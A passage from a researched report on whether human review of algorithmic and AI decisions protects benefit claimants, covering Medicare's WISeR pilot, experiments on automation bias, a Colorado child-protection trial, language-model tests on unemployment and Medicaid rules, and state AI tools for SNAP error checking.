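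The study is thin evidence about what caseworkers do. No caseworker took part, and it identifies ways the safeguard could fail but documents no actual failure. It found no violation of anyone's fundamental rights. The missing error rate is the more solid finding, because without it the city cannot know whether its caseworkers agree with Avola too often.

### Medicare's reviewers and how they are paid

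The most detailed recent records come from Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Doctors have rarely needed permission before treating a Medicare patient, but since 1 January 2026 patients in six states have needed prior authorisation (approval in advance) for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and some knee operations. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, expects the pilot, called WISeR, to reduce fraud and waste. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* cites an estimate that the pilot will affect 207,500 people in its first year.

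Six private companies assess the requests with the help of AI. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a clinician must review every denial, so the programme has a form of sign-off before action. One of the companies, Virtix Health, says in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that its AI can approve requests but not deny them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for its records of the programme. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September and more than 800 others in October. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduced the second batch.

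The records confirm that the companies earn money from denials. They can receive up to 20 per cent of the savings, according to EFF, or as much as $200 for denying a $1,000 procedure. A company loses the payment if the patient wins an appeal. CMS also reduces payments to companies that score badly for speed and accuracy, but EFF found that the reduction is only 5 to 10 per cent, which would still leave at least $180 of the $200. Medicare's regular contractors have no such incentive, because CMS pays them for what the reviews cost, according to a government opinion reprinted by congress.wiki (2026).

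The clinician who signs a denial works for the company that profits from it. That doesn't prove that any clinician has denied a request for financial reasons, but it is a reason to want evidence beyond the signature. The reviewers in the Dutch and Michigan cases lacked time, information or authority, but a Medicare reviewer could have all three and still have this conflict of interest.

Two of the companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. Over about 64 working days, 20,000 denials is about 310 a day. If a clinician spent 15 minutes on each, the two companies would have needed about ten clinicians reviewing denials full-time. At two minutes each, they would have needed only one or two. The number of clinicians and their working hours would therefore be good evidence of whether the reviews were meaningful.

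A high denial rate can be justified, since CMS chose services it considered prone to waste. Virtix attributes most of its denials to doctors not yet having sent the right documents. But according to Hanson, CMS wrote to the company in March about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". The law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that CMS's later findings against Virtix concerned its slowness, not the accuracy of its AI.

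Delay seems to have harmed patients whatever the software recommended. The companies were supposed to respond within three days, but one request waited 83 days. Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Yet doctors in Ohio wrote in March that patients were crying in pain while they waited, and one reported that some cases had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number they needed. These comments come from a feedback form, which people with complaints are more likely to fill in.

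In Washington state, more than 18,600 people used the affected services in 2024, according to Senator Cantwell's office. A survey of 16 hospitals there found that patients who used to have a procedure within about two weeks were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. Virtix says its average response time fell from almost nine days to half a day by the programme's eleventh week. Approving an injection later cannot undo the weeks a patient has already spent in pain.

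The best clue to what the clinicians contribute comes from Texas, where about 62 per cent of requests were approved at the first attempt and 84 per cent after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS. This means that 58 per cent of the requests that failed at first (22 of every 38) were approved later. If the physicians had the same documents as the AI, that is a very high override rate and suggests that they were exercising their own judgment. But the rate mainly shows that the first requests were incomplete if the patients' doctors had sent in missing paperwork before the review.

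Figures on appeals would help settle whether the remaining denials were right. Members of Congress have asked CMS for them, and *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, in Becker's, reports that their letter cited a 2018 finding that private Medicare plans overturned 75 per cent of denials on appeal. When journalists asked the companies for overall denial rates, those in Oklahoma and Texas referred them to CMS, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

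## Experiments on people who review machine advice

Office records can show how often staff overrule a computer, but rarely whether they were right to. Experimenters can control who sees advice, where it seems to come from and whether it is wrong. But most have to use invented cases, so participants risk little by disagreeing with the advice, and no claimant is harmed if they follow bad advice.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

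A reviewer with automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer against the evidence, would be a poor safeguard for every claimant. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes a second bias, selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person it concerns.

Suppose a fraud model gives high scores to two honest claimants, Jansen and El Amrani. A reviewer with automation bias accepts both scores, while a reviewer with selective adherence checks Jansen's file and clears it but accepts El Amrani's score. The second reviewer has overridden half of the scores, which looks like careful work.

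Research on American criminal courts found early signs of selective adherence. In experiments that Green and Chen published in 2019, lay people read the details of an arrest and predicted whether the defendant would offend again, with or without an algorithm's risk score. They followed the score more closely when it was high for a black defendant or low for a white one. Court records from Kentucky, which made risk scores mandatory before trial in 2011, suggested that judges likewise tended to accept low scores for white defendants and override similar scores for black defendants.

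These studies compared decisions made with a score to decisions made without advice, so they could not show whether people treat a computer's score differently from a human expert's. A good test of automation bias also needs separate evidence that contradicts the score, and these studies gave participants none. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc designed three experiments in the Netherlands to address both limitations.

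### Three teachers and a score

Participants acted as board members of a fictional secondary school that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide whether to trust the score or the assessment.

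The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that the scores came from either an algorithm or human consultants. Following the algorithm's score more often than the consultants' identical score would indicate automation bias. In the second and third studies, the researchers also varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher, which was either typically Dutch or El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Following the score more often when the teacher was named El Amrani would indicate selective adherence.

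The table gives the share of participants who followed the score and dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher. The last two columns cover only participants of Dutch descent.

| Study | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 2: 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
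| 3: 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

None of the studies found automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. Citizens treated advice from the algorithm and the consultants about equally, and civil servants trusted the algorithm less than the consultants. Citizens showed selective adherence, which means they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, while civil servants were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan surname.

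The civil servants answered a few weeks after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it made them more alert to discrimination, but acknowledge that some respondents may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially since the survey panel had links to the government. The study also cannot show how long any change in their behaviour lasted.

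The evidence of selective adherence among citizens is fairly weak. The result was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which is a test only for a difference in the predicted direction. Most of the gap between surnames also came from participants who believed consultants had produced the score. In that group, 6.2 per cent followed the score when the surname was Dutch and 12.9 per cent when it was Moroccan. Among those who believed an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 10.6 and 11.6 per cent. The contrast between the groups may be due to chance, but the study gives little support to the idea that stereotypes affect how people use computer advice in particular.

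The lack of automation bias also offers only limited reassurance. Participants were shown the contradictory evidence, whereas an official signing off on a Robodebt debt might have seen only the averaged income. The task had no correct answer, and the researchers had told participants that the score was 95 per cent accurate, so the large majority who overrode it may have been wrong.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested Dutch police officers with a mock predictive policing system. The officers followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not increase their trust. Such officers could stop a bad recommendation that looked wrong to them, but might also reject a good one because it contradicted a prejudice.

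### Professionals and a discriminatory model

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger test they ran for the European Commission's research centre. In 2023 they recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

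About a third of the professionals worked alone, and the others saw grades from one of two models. The "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" model used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it just as often as the fair one.

Professionals working alone favoured women. Those advised by the fair model showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic model discriminated against women and against Italian applicants.

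The professionals didn't follow either model closely. They chose an applicant with a clearly better grade only about 55 per cent of the time. In an office, overriding 45 per cent of such recommendations would look like vigorous review, yet the model's bias still affected the results. A high override rate therefore doesn't by itself show that reviewers are removing discrimination.

Participants had little incentive to resist, since most would have earned more by following either model completely. In later interviews, 13 volunteers saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Participants also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the research for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion best for reviewers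 who see the same facts as the model, because the professionals had the same information about each applicant as the generic model.

A smaller experiment had a more hopeful result. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a display of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Participants showed less ethnic and sex bias with the display than when they decided alone. But adding the display was only marginally better than showing the recommendations alone. The researchers had balanced the recommendations and generated the bias figures at random, so participants never had to detect a model that was actually biased.

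### Caseworkers and wrong answers

In the most relevant recent experiment for benefits, *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. The caseworkers came from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles and help people apply for SNAP but do not decide their claims. A control group of 31 answered alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers set in advance how many suggestions would be wrong.

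On average, caseworkers who saw the chatbot's suggestions answered 70 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 49 per cent in the control group. The next table shows the share of correct answers on the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
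| Medium (11 questions) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20 questions) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where caseworkers usually knew the answer. On these questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by about 45. The chatbot would therefore have to be right just over 80 per cent of the time on easy questions to avoid making caseworkers less accurate on average, compared with about 17 per cent on hard questions. The exact figures for easy questions are uncertain because there were only four such questions.

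Caseworkers could not tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its accuracy and their estimate of it was only 0.04. They reported following about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality. They also rejected good advice. With chatbots that were right at least 96 per cent of the time, caseworkers averaged 76 per cent accuracy, so they would have done better by copying every answer.

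### Child protection in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested machine advice on real decisions and measured what happened to the people concerned. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers decide which families reported for possible abuse or neglect should be investigated. They investigate about 30 per cent. For the trial, the county let the teams see an algorithm's score only for families chosen at random. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

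The score ranged from 1 to 20 and predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency. Workers did not have to consult it, but they recorded doing so in at least 73 per cent of cases where they could.

Children in the control group later had an average of 0.17 hospital admissions involving an injury. The average was about 0.03 lower when teams had access to the score, a fall of 21 per cent. The 95 per cent range runs from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent, so the result could be due to chance. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit, including those for injuries, also showed a statistically significant improvement. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, though not how to combine them. Children whose scores were temporarily unavailable fared much like the control group,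 which also supports their case.

The teams investigated families with high and low scores at about the same rate, and the tool hardly changed that. Access to the score still helped them choose better which families to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6 per cent otherwise, and the number of investigations did not rise.

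The meeting notes show that teams with access to the score were more likely to mention siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score helped because it saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which let them focus more on the new allegation. The benefit came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those in which teams expressed uncertainty in the notes.

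Several features of the trial may explain why it went better than most laboratory tests. Workers kept full control and faced no penalty for ignoring the score. They also knew about the new allegation, which the model did not use. They heard the full report before they saw the score, and the score came without a recommended decision. By contrast, an official who signs off on a proposed termination usually starts from the computer's decision.

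The teams were also deciding whom to investigate, not whether to take money away. An investigation can be intrusive and traumatic, but it gives someone a chance to find out that the suspicion was wrong before the agency takes further action. The closest equivalent in a benefits office is deciding which files to check, so the trial is better evidence for using scores to do that than for using them to stop payments.

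The trial also compared workers who had an algorithm with workers who did not, whereas a test of human sign-off would compare an algorithm acting alone with one whose proposals a person reviews. Legal constraints ruled out an algorithm-only group, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed. Even with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children did at least as well when workers made the decision with its help, though the difference was not statistically significant. Relying on the algorithm alone would also have led to more Hispanic and low-income families being investigated. These estimates are encouraging about human judgement, but they are weaker evidence than the trial's results.

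### What the invented cases leave out

Experiments have mostly tested the effect of what appears on the reviewer's screen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats human oversight first as a problem of how an organisation works and then as one of screen design. A participant in an online experiment can reject a score and move on to the next question, but an official may have a long queue, a manager who wants it cleared and a form to fill in for every disagreement.

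In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra work makes people less likely to disagree with AI. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check AI-suggested emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, while people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Correcting a figure takes far less work than writing a report to justify departing from the software, which caseworkers who use Avola may have to do.

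None of these experiments included a savings target like the Dutch benefits division's, or a manager who could punish a reviewer for being slow. Errors were unusually common in some of them. Every participant in the school experiment saw a conflict between the score and the written assessment, whereas an official might approve a hundred correct proposals before a wrong one appears. The experiments were also too short to show how years of approving proposals affect a reviewer. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites older research finding that people's skills can deteriorate when a machine takes over part of their work.

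Research on criminal courts, mostly American, provides a partial check on the laboratory results. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, but there is little evidence on when this improves their decisions.

### When review adds accuracy

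Review makes decisions more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose software proposes 1,000 terminations, of which 100 are wrong, and the reviewer catches half of the errors but also rejects 5 per cent of the correct proposals. The reviewer then corrects 50 errors and introduces 45.

- errors caught: 50 per cent of 100 = 50
- correct proposals rejected: 5 per cent of 900 = 45
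- wrong decisions after review: 100 − 50 + 45 = 95

The reviewer has barely improved on the software. If better software makes only 20 errors, the same reviewer catches 10 and wrongly rejects 49 correct proposals, which leaves 59 wrong decisions instead of 20. In general, if *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors the reviewer catches and *s* the share of correct proposals the reviewer spoils, review adds accuracy only when

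*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

On the 35 questions in the chatbot experiment, caseworkers answered correctly about 19 per cent of the time after a wrong suggestion (*c*) and incorrectly about 27 per cent of the time after a correct one (*s*). At these rates, the chatbot would have to be wrong on nearly 60 per cent of the questions before the caseworkers improved on its answers.

The formula counts all mistakes equally. An agency that considers wrongful termination the greater danger, as the majority did in *Goldberg*, could reasonably accept somewhat lower overall accuracy to prevent it.

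A recommendation can also change which errors people make without changing their overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than those who judged without one, but performed no better or worse overall. The study did not test benefits decisions, but a similar shift among fraud investigators could do serious harm. If they went from missing 20 frauds and accusing 5 innocent people to missing 10 and accusing 15, they would still make 25 mistakes, but they would accuse three times as many innocent people.

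Reviewers need a reliable way to tell errors from correct proposals if they are to catch more of the former without overturning more of the latter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish the recorded facts that both a judge and a machine can use, the relevant facts that only the judge sees, and noise, such as the judge's fatigue. Review is most likely to help when the extra facts are informative enough to outweigh the noise. The Colorado teams had an extra fact, the new allegation. The professionals in Italy and Germany had no extra facts about the applicants. The caseworkers had only their own knowledge of the rules, which on hard questions was hardly better than guessing.

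Reviewers also need the time and authority to use any extra facts, and a process in which disagreeing takes no more effort than agreeing.

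## Tests and pilots of language models and other AI checks

Reviewers could use their time better if software showed them which facts a file lacks. In a test built with Colorado's labour department, leading language models mostly failed to do this and decided cases when they should have asked for more information. American states are still buying AI tools to check food-assistance cases, because a federal law will soon make the states pay for their errors.

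### Unemployment cases with a fact missing

An unemployment claim often depends on a detail that neither the worker nor the employer has supplied. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions about Colorado's unemployment law, based on the materials that the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment uses to train its decision-makers. In 56 per cent of the questions, they withheld one to four necessary facts, so the correct answer was "inconclusive". The rest contained enough information to decide.

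In one of their cases, an employer permanently cuts a worker's pay from $35 an hour to $25, citing its budget. The worker quits within a week. Other employers in the area pay $32 to $38 for the same job. To receive benefits, the worker must have objected to the cut and not accepted the new terms, and the cut must have been unreasonable.

- size of the cut: $10 ÷ $35 = about 29 per cent
- gap to the lowest local rate: $32 − $25 = $7 an hour

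These figures make the cut look unreasonable, but under the guidance officials should also consider the employer's finances, whether it cut pay for everyone in the same type of job, and whether similar workers accepted the change. The description leaves out what happened to the worker's colleagues and whether the worker objected, although quitting so soon suggests an objection. An official could probably settle both points with two phone calls. If all the colleagues had accepted the same cut to keep the business open, the claim would look much weaker.

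Afane and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents. Each system received the relevant law and guidance with each question, so it did not have to rely only on its training. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| System | All facts, standard prompt | Facts missing, standard prompt | All facts, detailed instructions | Facts missing, detailed instructions |
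|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

With the standard prompt, the systems did well on complete cases but averaged only 15 per cent on incomplete ones, because they usually declared the worker eligible or ineligible anyway. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

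The standard prompt probably made this worse, because it asked for a "clear determination" without mentioning that the system could decline to give one. The result still matters, since a busy official might write a similar prompt, but it partly reflects the prompt's wording. The detailed prompt told the models to answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing. All three models that received it got better at incomplete cases, but GPT-5.2 also began to withhold decisions in cases it could have decided.

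The researchers' own method, called SPEC, avoids much of this trade-off by making the model look for gaps before it decides. After retrieving the relevant law and guidance, it uses separate calls to the model to:

1. list what the law and guidance require for this kind of case
2. compare each requirement with the stated facts, and mark it as satisfied or unaddressed
3. check that comparison, and judge whether any remaining gap could change the outcome

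The system decides only if no critical gap remains, and otherwise lists the missing facts. Using Sonnet 4.5, SPEC got 89 per cent of complete cases and 89 per cent of incomplete ones right. With the standard prompt, the same model got 8 per cent of incomplete cases right. When the researchers merged SPEC's final check with the step before it, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70 per cent.

A list of missing facts could also help the official who signs off. For example, if the list shows that the file doesn't mention an objection, the official knows what to ask the worker. An official who receives only a denial has to work out what might be wrong with it, and automation bias makes them less likely to do so. Afane and colleagues make a similar argument but did not test SPEC with officials.

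A score of 89 per cent would still leave many mistakes in a busy office. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which real adjudicators sought more facts in 87 per cent of claims. If 870 of every 1,000 claims lacked a necessary fact, SPEC would decide about 96 of them too early, while GPT-5.2 with the standard prompt would decide 609 too early. Real files are also messier than the test cases and may contain conflicting accounts or ambiguous facts. The same team designed SPEC and wrote the questions, so a trial on old claims from another state would be a useful check.

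### Newer models and other tests of benefits law

The four systems in the Colorado test date from around the end of 2025. There seem to be no published results for newer models on the same questions, so the 15 per cent is a poor guide to how well a system bought today would perform. Newer models may still have the problem, though, as Afane and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark on which larger models were no better at declining to answer unanswerable questions.

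In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for Medicaid income limits in every state and the District of Columbia, without letting them look anything up. The models gave the right limit in 48 to 68 per cent of answers about pregnant women and infants, but in only 21 to 28 per cent of answers about parents. Some wrong answers were another state's real limit. Asked about infants in New Mexico, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's limit of 405 per cent of the federal poverty level.

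A caseworker could easily miss such a mistake, because the number is a real Medicaid limit. But Feng ran both models with little or no reasoning, and an agency's tool would normally be given the state's rules. The results are mainly a warning to people who ask a chatbot about eligibility without checking its sources.

AI tools that look up the law also make mistakes. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked three research tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about states' unemployment laws. Westlaw AI answered 58 per cent correctly, Lexis+ AI 64 per cent, and STARA, which some of the researchers had helped develop, 83 per cent. Westlaw AI wrongly answered that Alaska may recover SNAP overpayments from someone's unemployment benefits, and it cited unrelated sections of the law. An agency that relied on that answer could take money from claimants without legal authority.

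The researchers also found mistakes in the answer key, which federal lawyers had spent months compiling. Correcting it raised STARA's accuracy to 92 per cent. They made these corrections mainly by checking STARA's apparent errors, so the higher figure is not comparable with the two commercial tools' scores.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Benefits law often has exceptions with their own exceptions. Suppose a claimant must attend a renewal interview unless they were in hospital that day, but this exception does not apply if they left in time to reschedule. A claimant who is still in hospital at the rescheduling deadline keeps the benefit, while one who went home three weeks earlier and did not reschedule loses it. A model that applies only the interview requirement would wrongly cut off the first claimant.

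*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested language models on 225 scenarios, many with chains of exceptions like this one. The scenarios covered two UK immigration requirements and invented rules on spacecraft certification and construction insurance. None concerned benefits. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. It rejected a valid case in each of the other seven, and when the researchers ran those scenarios ten times each, it failed all 70 trials. A prompt written to fix the problem reduced the wrongful rejections to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals.

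By April, most of these errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed, so the March results were out of date. An agency that tests and approves a model may be using a different version a month later, and the next change could make it less accurate. The agency would need to repeat its tests regularly or require a fixed version in its contract.

All three authors work for Aethis, a company that is deploying the rule engine they recommend instead. A language model helps write the engine's rules in code, and ordinary software then applies them the same way every time. The engine got all 225 scenarios right, but the paper acknowledges that the correct answers came from the same formal rules the engine applies. Robodebt's software would also have got a perfect score on a test that treated income averaging as correct.

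On 20 especially difficult insurance scenarios, GPT-5.4 matched the engine, and three other model set-ups each failed the same scenario. The engine did better than three leading models on 949 cases from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks written by other researchers. This is stronger evidence, although Aethis chose which nine tasks to use and ran the comparison itself. The company has published its scenarios and code, so others can repeat the work. In its current pilot, the engine prepares immigration assessments, and solicitors make the decisions.

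For benefits agencies, an advantage of written rules is that outsiders can inspect them before they affect anyone. This protects claimants only if someone actually checks the rules against the law.

### What a payment error costs a state

States have a financial reason not to wait for better tests, because the 2025 budget law will charge them for payment errors from 1 October 2027. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that they are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to find mistakes in SNAP cases before benefits go out. The table shows the cost shares for the first year and where the states stood in fiscal 2025, according to Bergh and Rosenbaum's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (2026).

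| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | States at that level in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | 9 |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | None in the first year | 6, plus the District of Columbia |

States can use their error rate for fiscal 2025 or 2026, whichever is better for them. On the 2025 rates, they would pay about $9 billion in the first year. A late amendment delayed the charge for the states with the highest rates, so Georgia, at 15.21 per cent, would owe nothing in the first year, while New Jersey, which cut its rate from 14.33 to 6.86 per cent, may owe about $100 million.

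A small improvement can save a state tens of millions of dollars if its rate is close to a threshold. Nevada's rate was 6.22 per cent, and Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate its 5 per cent share at about $50 million, so its benefits total roughly $1 billion a year.

- reduction needed: just over 0.22 per cent of $1 billion = about $2.2 million in errors
- saving: about $50 million, or roughly $23 for each dollar of error removed

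The state could make that reduction by correcting wages that a caseworker had mistyped, or by turning away households whose cases are hard to get right, since the payment error rate excludes households that are denied benefits. Suppose a state pays 1,000 eligible households $300 a month each, and its errors total $24,000, of which $15,000 comes from 100 households with irregular wages. The agency then demands more documents from those 100 households and denies them benefits when they cannot supply everything in time.

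- error rate before: $24,000 ÷ $300,000 = 8 per cent
- error rate after: $9,000 ÷ $270,000 = about 3.3 per cent

The state's share of costs would fall from 10 per cent to nothing, even though it had wrongly turned away 100 eligible families. Bergh and Rosenbaum note that wrongful denials carry no comparable penalty. They work for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the charge. CBPP's *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports research finding that one in three applicants are denied because they could not get through the process, not because they are ineligible.

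Bergh and Rosenbaum write that some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making SNAP harder to get. Participation has fallen by more than 4.5 million people since the law passed, but the law also cut SNAP in other ways, so the drop does not show how many people lost benefits because of the error rate. In October 2026 a Senate committee reported a farm bill that would delay the charge, according to a Congressional Research Service note that Chohlas-Wood cites.

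### Michigan's MiCARA and Nevada's risk scores

Michigan's error rate of 9.89 per cent would cost the state about $300 million in the first year. Michigan checks SNAP cases before approval with the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), which combines AI with fixed rules. The tool runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The state's health department, MDHHS, lists wrongly budgeted income, incomplete documents and data-entry mistakes among the usual causes of errors. A tool that compares documents with a caseworker's entries might catch some of these.

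In March 2026 the department's chief operating officer, David Knezek, told state senators that it had done 17,500 reviews in three months. Blake reports that the reviews found $150,000 in potential errors, which would be about $8.60 a review. But Michigan Public quotes Knezek as linking the $150,000 to only about 1,500 reviews, or $100 each. The results of the other 16,000 are unclear.

Neither average shows how well MiCARA works, because the errors were only "potential" and the state has not published how many caseworkers confirmed, how much was underpayment or how often the tool flagged a correct case. If it flagged 1,500 cases and 1,200 had no errors, 1,200 households might have waited longer or had to find more documents. If only 100 had no errors, MiCARA could help claimants as well as the state, since a mistake caught before payment cannot become a debt.

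Knezek also said that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud", although a payment error is usually an honest mistake by a claimant or the agency. Confusing the two is unfortunate in Michigan, where MiDAS treated discrepancies as fraud. Applicants learn that the state may verify their information through "data matching and review processes", but most people would not realize from this phrase that AI is involved.

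In July 2026 the ACLU of Michigan sent the department a letter and a request for records (*Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications*, 2026). It asked for error rates, including for applicants with limited English, and for the procedures staff follow when MiCARA flags a case. It also asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. Without the reasoning, a caseworker would have to search the whole file for the supposed problem.

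The ACLU also asked whether Michigan had obtained federal approval. The Food and Nutrition Service (2025) requires states to seek its approval before they use AI in SNAP, because such tools may introduce bias or errors into eligibility decisions. A state has to explain how the tool would affect access to benefits and the work of its staff. Any application from Michigan could therefore contain answers to several of the ACLU's questions.

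Nevada has spent about $1 million on a system from SAS, a data and AI company. The system gives the state's SNAP cases a risk score each month, and staff first investigate those where an error seems likely and expensive. SAS says the scores helped staff find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months. If all of these would otherwise have continued for a year, correcting them would save about $1.6 million, or nearly three-quarters of the reduction Nevada needs to get its error rate below 6 per cent.

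SAS has a product to sell, and its announcement gives no figure for underpayments found. This matters to claimants because a tool used to find underpayments as well as overpayments could get some families more food. Nevada would have to re-examine a sample of the cases that closed after a high score, including those in which the household stopped responding, to support its assurance that the scores have caused no erroneous denials.

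West Virginia has bought the same system for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully working by early 2027, and Florida has set aside $4 million for machine learning. Seven members of Congress from Florida wrote in August that the technology was "relatively unproven". Amanda Renteria, who runs the civic technology group Code for America, told Axios that states should try such programmes in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. In Indiana's rollout, the counties that had not switched to the new system provided a useful comparison.

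### A simulation with an assumed AI

Chohlas-Wood's simulation is the most detailed estimate of what these tools might achieve, but it did not run an AI on any case. It used federal audit data on SNAP households to compare three ways of choosing what staff check before benefits go out: risk scores, flags from a language model, and both together. In 27 of the 49 jurisdictions studied, the error rate started at 6 per cent or more. Risk scores alone brought 25 of them below 6 per cent, flags alone 19, and the combination 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time.

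The simulation assumed that the AI would flag 80 per cent of the errors visible in a file and that 80 per cent of its flags would be right. Staff would take five minutes to check a flag and would correct 80 per cent of the real errors. Without a flag, they would take ten minutes to check one part of a case and have a 50 per cent chance of correcting the errors in it. Much of the AI's advantage comes from these assumptions, which are plausible but which nobody has measured in a SNAP office.

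The assumption about false flags matters most to claimants. For every 1,000 visible errors, the AI would produce 800 correct flags. The number of false ones depends on how often its flags are right:

- if 80 per cent are right: 200 false flags, and about 83 hours of checking
- if 30 per cent are right: about 1,870 false flags, and about 222 hours of checking

At the simulation's assumed cost to the state of $30 an hour, the extra checking would cost only about $4,200. That is little for a state trying to avoid a $50 million bill, but more than 1,600 additional false flags could mean delays or new demands for documents. Chohlas-Wood varied nine sets of assumptions, including how many errors the AI detects, but not the share of its flags that are false.

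The simulation also leaves out people whom an agency wrongly turns away. Chohlas-Wood recommends first comparing real AI flags with human assessments, then running pilots that also measure waiting times, paperwork and access to the correct benefit amount. A state could add a random control group, as the Colorado child-protection trial did. It would hide the flags from staff in some cases and compare the decisions.

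### Whether an agent decides alone

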